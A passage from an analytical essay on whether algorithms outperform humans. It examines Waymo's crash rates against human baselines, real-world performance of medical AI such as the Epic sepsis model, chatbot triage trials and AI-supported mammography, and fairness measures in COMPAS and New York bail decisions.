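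Location has a larger effect. Waymo uses human data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, and weights the data towards the areas where its cars drive most. Its human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for unreported crashes, found a rate of 1.27. The correction explains only a small part of the difference, and location presumably explains most of the rest. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90 per cent below its own baseline and 47 per cent below the lower one. Waymo's rate is better than either baseline, but the size of the reduction depends so much on the choice that the 90 per cent figure should be quoted with its baseline.

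For all reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 35 per cent in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that this might reflect inconsistent reporting to police. Data on human drivers support that explanation. Around San Francisco, 53 per cent of their recorded crashes involved an injury, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix, as we would expect if fewer minor crashes were recorded around San Francisco.

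Dividing human crashes by miles, instead of crashed vehicles by miles, would hide much of the machine's advantage. American police reports describe about 1.8 vehicles per crash, and each vehicle's miles count towards the human total, so this mistake makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Time of day may also make Waymo look worse. In the IIHS study, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human ones. Late-night driving is generally more dangerous, but neither comparison adjusts for it because the human mileage data don't show when people drive.

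### Corrections that lower it

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human drivers. Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars crash less, but injury claims were still 90 per cent lower than for people driving the latest cars, so modern equipment explains little of the gap.

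Driverless crashes hurt people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. A human-driven car always has someone in it to injure, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody aboard. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated the effect using crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of crashes with a human driver, 28 per cent of all driverless crashes and 44 per cent of driverless crashes with a passenger aboard. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference between human and driverless crashes.

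Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell as much as crashes with injuries. This is good evidence against the idea that injuries fell only because some cars were empty. Driving empty also adds traffic, but at an 82 per cent lower injury rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injuries rose.

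The remaining correction is to the choice of human drivers. Both comparisons use all drivers, including drunk ones. Streetsblog USA's headline called that standard "way too low", and Britain's legal standard instead refers to careful and competent drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare machines either with how people drive or with how well they could drive. Waymo uses a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger in its simulations, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

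We can still estimate a rough limit. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol featured in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. Suppose we remove all of these crashes from the human record, ignore any overlap and assume that the drivers responsible covered no miles. If the same percentages apply to serious injuries, the expected number of crashes falls from 58 to 27, and Waymo's three are still 89 per cent fewer. Police may often miss distraction, so an attentive driver could be safer than this adjusted average, but would have to be about nine times safer to match Waymo. For deaths, the lower human rate would raise the number of death-free miles required by the rule of three from 275 million to about 590 million.

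### Who supplies the data?

Waymo employees wrote the main peer-reviewed papers, and the company gains from the results. Waymo points out that it publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is more independent because its authors built their own human baseline and judged the crashes themselves, but they still depended on Waymo for the mileage and for descriptions of the crashes. Operators' reports can be incomplete. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a rival, dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise failed to report the crash fully to the regulator.

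Jang found signs that operators' wording affects judgments of who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model identified only 7 of these crashes from the operators' descriptions. Teoh and colleagues also relied on descriptions to make this judgment, so their finding that Waymo rear-ends other vehicles 91 per cent less often may be somewhat too favourable.

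Another of Jang's tests doesn't depend on mileage or the operators' wording. In every rear-end crash between two vehicles, one vehicle strikes the other, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Unless they brake oddly and cause other vehicles to hit them, they are much better than humans at not hitting the car ahead. Jang found no sign of such braking in the data.

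The evidence applies only to Waymo. No other operator publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate a comparable rate, and a company with a poor record has little reason to start doing so. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which used human Uber drivers in San Francisco as a baseline, found that Cruise had more crashes per mile than Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that these cars are safer "on a limited scale" but said that current data collection was not adequate for monitoring a large expansion. CleanTechnica (2025) argued that proof across many environments will take billions of miles.

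### Software updates and shared faults

Waymo's mileage total combines many versions of its software. If an update changes how the cars drive, earlier miles are weaker evidence about the cars now on the road. If a new version drove 20 million miles without a death before it was replaced, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its death rate at 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the national human rate. Waymo replies that recent driving dominates the total, and the cars did drive about 100 million of the 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026. Waymo also evaluates each version before release, using simulation and other tests. The crash record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's way of developing software has worked so far, but weaker evidence about any particular version.

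Cars that run the same software can also share a fault. In June 2026 nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were under recall after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. One person's misreading of a sign doesn't put thousands of other drivers at risk of the same error. A single update can correct every car, which isn't possible with human drivers, but the first fix may not work. Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some problems persisted after a software fix.

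The rule of three assumes that deaths occur independently, so it is less reliable when many cars share a fault. Suppose a fleet never kills anyone in ordinary driving but has a hidden fault that, once in a billion miles on average, makes many cars fail together and kills 20 people. Its long-run rate is 2 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national human rate, but it has a 76 per cent chance of driving 271.3 million miles without a death. Counting crashes would probably not reveal such a fault before it killed people, so developers have to look for it in other ways, such as simulating unusual conditions and limiting how many cars receive an update at once.

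## Does an advantage found in testing hold in use?

Waymo's crash record comes from the streets where its cars carry passengers, so it measures how they perform in use. Most of the evidence about medical and judicial algorithms comes from tests on stored or invented cases. An algorithm that beats humans in those tests may not beat them in a real clinic or court because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the test cases and the cases a system handles in use. Refusing to use the algorithm leads to more deaths only if it keeps its advantage despite that difference.

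### Why performance changes

One reason an advantage may not hold in use is that the mix of people differs from the test. In an invented example, 80 per cent of the test cases are simple, compared with only 40 per cent of cases at the hospital that buys the algorithm.

| | Algorithm (% correct) | Doctors (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 95 | 85 |
| Complex cases | 60 | 75 |
| All cases in the test | 88 | 83 |
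| All cases at the hospital | 74 | 79 |

The algorithm is as accurate on each type of case as before, but its overall accuracy falls by 14 points at the hospital while the doctors' falls by only 4, so its 5-point lead becomes a 5-point deficit. A shift like this weakens a superiority claim only if it harms the algorithm more than the humans. Here the algorithm is ahead only where more than 60 per cent of cases are simple. A hospital that knows its own mix of cases can use the test results to work out whether the algorithm would be ahead there. It could also give the simple cases to the algorithm and the complex ones to doctors, and get 83 per cent right.

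That correction fails if accuracy on each type of case changes too. Different equipment can cause this, for example when a new scanner produces brighter images than the one used in testing and the algorithm mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour. Accuracy can also shift over time as diseases, treatments and record-keeping change.

An algorithm may also have learned a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives the right answer in the test data for the wrong reason. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine only for patients too ill to leave their beds. An algorithm could score well there by recognising images from the portable machine, but it would fail at a clinic that uses one for everybody. More test cases from the hospital would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same pattern.

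Finally, people may behave differently because the system is in use. Nurses who get too many false alarms start to ignore them, and patients may learn which words get them an early appointment. (In war, an enemy has reason to cause such changes deliberately.)

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to American hospitals, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

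Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 of their hospital's admissions from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18 per cent of admissions but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Staff had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught.

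Distribution shift does not fully explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also measured sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. The model also used antibiotics to make its predictions, a kind of shortcut that lets it "predict" sepsis a doctor already suspects and so score well without warning anybody. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition, but thought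 the definition had little value for hospitals or patients.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests whose AUCs also varied widely, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals train this version on their own patients, whereas the first used the same fixed formula everywhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. But in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

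The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one site would need to alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model did worst at the two specialist centres, where patients were more complex. Laboratory speed also mattered, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory, in Atlanta, and 30 per cent at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught at Michigan from 60 to 42 per cent.

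When the model was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before the first order that showed a clinician suspected sepsis. This is promising, but it doesn't establish that the model did better than the staff, because it leaves out every case the model missed. Wong and colleagues also did not ask the clinicians for predictions to compare with the model's, or measure whether the alerts saved lives.

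### Chatbots and the people who use them

In use, a medical chatbot has to work from whatever a worried person types rather than a doctor's tidy summary. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford tested how much this matters in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home.

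When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same chatbots named one in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than the control group. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines did better, at over 40 per cent.

The gap was much smaller for choosing the right course of action, which the chatbots alone did in 56.3 per cent of cases and their users in less than 44.2 per cent. That choice decides whether a patient gets to hospital in time, and the chatbots were mediocre at it even with all the facts. Their high score for naming conditions was therefore a poor guide to how many people they would help, even before users were involved.

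Small differences in wording could lead to dangerous advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other mentioned a "terrible headache" and a stiff neck, and GPT-4o suggested resting in a dark room.

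Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, objected that the participants were asking about made-up scenarios and might behave differently when asking about their own health. Unlike a person with gallstones, who knows where it hurts and can answer a follow-up question, participants knew only what was on the page and had less reason to persist. This may well have lowered the scores, but the control group worked under the same limits, and the scenarios listed important details that a real patient might never notice. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the finding that chatbots gave their users no advantage.

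The trial shows that a model's score when tested alone doesn't predict how well its users will do. In *Medical chatbots*, the biostatistician Lumley (2026) considered whether it was unfair to judge the chatbots on incomplete information, and replied that doctors have to learn which questions to ask. That is true, but the trial had no group in which doctors questioned the participants, so it can't show that doctors would have done better.

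The chatbots in the trial date from 2024, and OpenAI says it has retired the model tested and current versions are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three newer models in July 2026 on four scripted patients whose opening messages mostly sounded harmless. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, no model did this. But one patient who seemed to have food poisoning was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection, and even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Four scripts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that models newer than those in the Oxford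 trial still have the problem and that part of it is easy to fix.

Artificial tests can also make a system look worse than it is. In one test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticises the test for requiring a single letter as the answer, arguing that language models behave differently when they choose from a list than when they reply freely.

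### A gain that survived: breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

In the results published in 2025, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. They also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, because screening also detects some that would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years.

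In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial aimed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse than standard reading, a margin fixed in advance. It met that aim but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

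*Sensitivity*, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, with no increase in false positives. But sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, which would have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, and the other 1.2 extra cancers per 1,000 might have surfaced in later years or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that most of them were small and invasive, which suggests a real benefit, but nobody has yet measured the effect on deaths.

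MASAI tested radiologists supported by AI. AI took the place of the second reader for most scans, and the results were at least about as good. This supports using AI to replace many second readings, but it doesn't show that AI alone reads mammograms better than radiologists do. Rejecting this arrangement would take up a great deal of radiologists' time, and Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. Whether rejecting it would also lead to more deaths depends on what radiologists would do with the time it saves.

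### Faster, but no more accurate

The gain in Sweden doesn't mean that every approved system will help. In the 2026 ALLIANCE trial, Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model that may be sold in Europe for medical use. The control group could use any other resource. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that physicians with the software put the right diagnosis first in 33.3 per cent of cases, compared with 35.0 per cent for the control group. The software cut the average time per case from 206 seconds to 94.

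Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the two groups had scored 22.2 and 23.3 per cent before consulting anything. The software therefore helped about as much as ordinary references did. If the researchers had banned references, as Microsoft's researchers did in their first study, the software would have looked like a clear success.

Comparing the system alone with people who use it helps to explain such failures.

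| People and measure | System alone (%) | People with it (%) | People without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people naming a condition (Oxford trial) | 94.9 | Under 34.5 | Over 40 with a search engine |
| Physicians' diagnostic reasoning score with GPT-4 (reviewed by Sánchez) | 92 | 76 | 74 |
| Physicians' first diagnosis with Prof. Valmed (ALLIANCE) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |

In the first two trials, the system could produce the right answers, but its users did not benefit from them. In ALLIANCE the system was usually wrong, so using it better could not have helped much. The physicians were nonetheless 57 per cent confident on average in diagnoses that were right a third of the time.

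Three rare diseases are also a very small sample of cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, another randomised trial, students with a language model chose the right diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for students without one. For one disease the figures were 85.3 per cent and zero, so replacing a single case could change the result of a trial with so few.

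### What each study design can show

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the algorithm on stored cases | Whether it predicts the recorded outcomes | Whether it works elsewhere, and how people respond to it |
| Outside validation | Test it on cases from a new place | Whether its accuracy carries over to that place | Whether it carries over to the next one |
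| Silent running | Let it make live predictions that staff can't see | Whether it works on data as they arrive, and how it compares with staff who don't have its help | What staff would do with its advice |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets the algorithm | How introducing it changes errors or health | Whether the effect holds in other settings or for other versions |
| Monitoring after release | Record results in routine use | Rare harms and decline over time | What would have happened without it |

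A study can combine these designs, as Michigan's 2021 test did by using stored cases for an outside validation. A randomised study can still be unrealistic. The Oxford and ALLIANCE trials randomised their participants but used cases on paper, while the Michigan test involved real patients.

Silent running is especially useful for testing a superiority claim because the algorithm and the staff judge the same patients at the same moment without influencing each other. Once alerts are live, the staff's judgments are no longer independent of the algorithm's. In the test of Epic's new version, an alert might have prompted staff to order antibiotics and cultures. Those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could have been counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis, which suggests that the effect was small. They would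 have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

Only a randomised trial shows directly what happens to patients when a hospital introduces an algorithm, and it tests only the arrangements it includes. Neither MASAI nor the Dane County trial had a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so neither could show whether replacing humans saves lives. Researchers could reasonably require good results from silent running and supervised use before adding such a group.

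Monitoring, which some regulators require, can cover far more cases than a trial. But it needs a human baseline from another source, as Waymo's record does, and once every hospital uses the algorithm, there may be no human baseline left.

### How long a finding lasts

The outcomes that matter most to patients can take years to measure, and developers update their software in the meantime. MASAI, which used version 1.7 of its software, enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported interval cancers in 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The update therefore made the software better at spotting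 cancers that radiologists already find, but not those they miss. MASAI's results probably still apply to the newer version, although stored scans can't show how radiologists would respond to its scores.

It can be hard to tell which version of a chatbot a study tested. Hua and colleagues used an OpenAI model under the name "chat-latest", which OpenAI reassigns from one version to the next. A hospital could insist on a fixed version, but its patients would still change, and it would miss improvements like those in Epic's second model. A precaution with fewer drawbacks is to run each new version on the old test cases, and then silently beside the current version, before switching to it. Unfavourable findings also go out of date, so the Oxford trial is weak evidence about how much today's chatbots help their users.

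Human performance can also change once an algorithm is in use. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors examining patients without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI became routine in their work and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. But Emanuel and colleagues expect doctors who rely on AI to lose skill. If that happened here, an AI that found adenomas in 25 per cent of patients by itself would have gone from worse than the doctors to better without improving. A hospital that then stopped using AI would be left with less skilled doctors, at least for a while. Relying on an algorithm can therefore make it harder to stop using, even if it was no better than the doctors when they started.

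## Can an algorithm be shown to be fairer than a human?

A court could establish that an algorithm makes fewer errors than its judges without knowing who suffers the remaining errors. Under the trade-off argument, fairer errors would be another advantage of the algorithm. Testing whether its errors are fairer requires choosing a measure of fairness, and the common measures usually conflict.

### Measures of fairness

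Suppose a court flags some defendants as high risk, and some defendants go on to reoffend. Researchers can compare two groups of defendants, such as Black and white defendants, on any of these measures:

- *Calibration*: a risk score means the same thing in both groups. Of the people given a risk of 30 per cent, 30 per cent reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
- *Predictive parity*: of the people the court flags, the same share reoffend in both groups.
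- *Equal false positive rates*: of the people who don't reoffend, the court flags the same share in both groups.
- *Equal false negative rates*: of the people who do reoffend, the court fails to flag the same share in both groups.
- *Equal rates of selection*, or statistical parity: the court flags the same share of each group.

A judge who interprets a flag will care about predictive parity, because it means a flag is equally informative for everyone. Defendants who would have stayed out of trouble have more reason to care about false positive rates, because these show how often the court flags people like them.

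### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' criminal records over the two years after they were scored, and counted any score above 4 as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

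Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. About 60 per cent of both the Black and the white defendants it rated as high risk reoffended. Other researchers showed that its scores were also calibrated. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analysed data on 6,150 of the defendants and found that each side was right by its own measure. The error rates were also clearly unequal at a cut-off of 7, which some critics had argued was more suitable than 4.

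The two sides disputed whether COMPAS was fair, but the trade-off argument depends on whether it was fairer than judges deciding without it. Neither side had measured how fairly judges would have treated the same defendants without the tool.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings were connected. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share who reoffend. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend, TPR (true positive rate) the share of reoffenders who are flagged, and FPR the false positive rate. Then:

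FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The formula follows from counting people. True positives make up *p* × TPR of the group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, and PPV and TPR are both 60 per cent.

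| | Group with a base rate of 50% | Group with a base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 120 |
| False positives | 200 | 80 |
| False negatives | 200 | 80 |
| True negatives | 300 | 720 |
| False negative rate (%) | 40 | 40 |
| False positive rate (%) | 40 | 10 |
| Share flagged (%) | 50 | 20 |

The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.1 for the second. The court could cut the first group's rate to 10 per cent by flagging fewer people in that group. But if PPV stayed at 60 per cent, the court would then flag only 15 per cent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60 per cent of the second group's.

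In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. The base rates come from arrest records, which uneven policing can distort.

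Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't reoffend. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate, and they can approximately hold only if one of those exceptions approximately holds. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but don't guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which wouldn't help a court distinguish between defendants.

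The theorem applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan pointed out. If base rates differ and nobody predicts perfectly, critics can always find a measure by which an algorithm, or any judge, is unfair. So an algorithm's failure on one measure is no reason to prefer the judge. Choosing between them requires comparing how far each falls short, and on which measures.

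### Measuring fairness in people who don't give probabilities

Comparing an algorithm's fairness with a judge's is hard because judges set bail or release defendants but rarely state probabilities. Researchers therefore can't check whether judges are calibrated, or compare the average scores judges give to different groups. Researchers can easily compare selection rates, but error rates and predictive parity depend on what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody observes.

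The economist Gary Becker proposed a way round this called the *outcome test*, which compares outcomes only among people who received a favourable decision. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, the bank may be demanding more of Black applicants. But the test can mislead. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) gives the example of an invented bank that lends to anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to repay. In one group 71 per cent of borrowers repay, and in the other 64 per cent do. The bank holds everyone to the same standard, but more of the first group are far above it. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that the bank had discriminated against the first group.

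Gaebler and Goel propose inferring discrimination only if a group also receives fewer loans. They proved that this combined test gives the right answer if one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as the chance of repayment rises. They applied it to searches by 56 Californian police forces, using data on 2.8 million stops. The ordinary outcome test suggested discrimination against white people in a third of the forces, while the combined test consistently found discrimination against Black and Hispanic people.

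The combined test can show which group a decision-maker disfavours, but not by how much, and it is sometimes inconclusive. If it found that both a judge and an algorithm disfavoured Black defendants, we still wouldn't know which was fairer.

### New York's judges

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimated how much judges' release rates differ between white and Black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning that both would miss court or be arrested again if released, or that neither would. The study counts any such difference as discrimination, whatever the judges intended. A judge who relies on criminal records without considering race can therefore discriminate if past policing has given Black defendants longer records than equally risky white defendants.

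The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Arnold and colleagues extended the trend across strict and lenient judges to estimate how many defendants in each group would misbehave if the court released everyone. Angelova and colleagues used a similar method in their study of judges who overrule an algorithm. The other figures in this table follow from that estimate by Arnold and colleagues.

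| | White defendants (%) | Black defendants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Released and misbehaved | 20.4 | 23.1 |
| Released and behaved | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| Would misbehave if released (estimate) | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Release rate among those who would misbehave | 59 | 53 |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 86 | 82 |

The fifth row is the second divided by the fourth, and the last row is the equivalent figure for defendants who would behave. White defendants fare better in both comparisons. The average of the two gaps, weighted by how many defendants would misbehave, is 4.7 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points among all defendants. After adjusting for differences between courts and periods, Arnold and colleagues attributed 4.2 points (62 per cent) of a 6.8-point gap to discrimination. Extending the trend as a straight line instead of a flexible curve raised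 this to 5.4 points (79 per cent). By the more cautious estimate, 87 per cent of the judges discriminated against Black defendants.

This result doesn't depend much on the trend. If the estimate for white defendants is right, the share of Black defendants who would misbehave would have to be 51.6 per cent, not 43.6, for the discrimination to disappear.

However, we can't tell from predictive parity, the measure that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, which group these judges favoured, because the result depends on the estimate. On the cautious estimate, 67 per cent of detained Black defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 61 per cent of detained white defendants, which suggests that the judges were stricter with white defendants. On the straight-line estimate, the figures are 55 and 58 per cent, which suggests that they were stricter with Black defendants.

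### An algorithm on the same cases

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), the same researchers applied their definition to an algorithm that used the current charge and criminal history, but not race. They set its threshold so that it would release 73 per cent of defendants, as the judges had. Its release rate would have been 10.4 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, and 7.9 points higher when comparing defendants with the same misconduct potential. For a simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used risk assessment, the second gap was 6.7 points.

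Arnold and colleagues reported the judges' and algorithms' results separately, but we can compare them because the cases, the overall release rate and the cautious estimates of misconduct were the same. The last two rows of this table are rough calculations from the published estimates.

| Gap in release rates, white minus Black (percentage points) | Judges | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 6.8 | 10.4 |
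| Defendants with the same misconduct potential | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Only those who would misbehave | 6.0 | 16.4 |
| Only those who would behave | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The algorithm discriminated almost twice as much as the judges by the researchers' measure. Nearly all of its racial gap came from defendants who would have misbehaved. It would have released 65 per cent of the white defendants in that group and only 49 per cent of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would have behaved, its gap was slightly smaller than the judges', and too small to distinguish from zero. People could reasonably call the algorithm as fair as the judges if they think the worst injustice is to jail someone who would have caused no trouble, but not if they object to leniency for white offenders.

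The wider gap doesn't seem to have come with greater accuracy either. By these estimates, about 22 per cent of all defendants would be released and then misbehave, whether the judges or the algorithm decided. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which used a similar algorithm on New York cases from the same period, had simulated both fewer missed court dates and smaller racial disparities. But it measured misconduct more narrowly and relied on different assumptions about the people judges had detained. Citing New York as proof that algorithms are fairer therefore requires defending those assumptions.

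### Correcting the algorithm

Even if an algorithm is less fair than judges, it may be easier to correct. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8 per cent) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. This is a gap in scores, so we can't compare it with the gaps in release rates above. The gap was caused by the information the algorithm used. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way if released.

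The researchers removed the gap by adjusting the algorithm's inputs before fitting it. If Black defendants had, on average, half a conviction more than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, the researchers would subtract half a conviction from every Black defendant's record. They would adjust every other item in the same way. The new algorithm's squared prediction error was 12.1 per cent lower than the conventional one's, because the researchers had also corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

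Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected algorithm will generally still be unfair by some other definition. It may also break American anti-discrimination law because it explicitly uses race, although a conventional algorithm may break that law too, by giving equally risky people different scores.

Courts could, in principle, correct their judges too. Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas on the share of each racial group that judges release. Applying quotas only to the most discriminatory judges cut average discrimination by 36 per cent, and applying them to every judge almost eliminated it. A fair comparison would therefore be between a corrected algorithm and corrected judges, though imposing quotas on judges might be much harder than adjusting an algorithm.

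### The fairness-accuracy frontier

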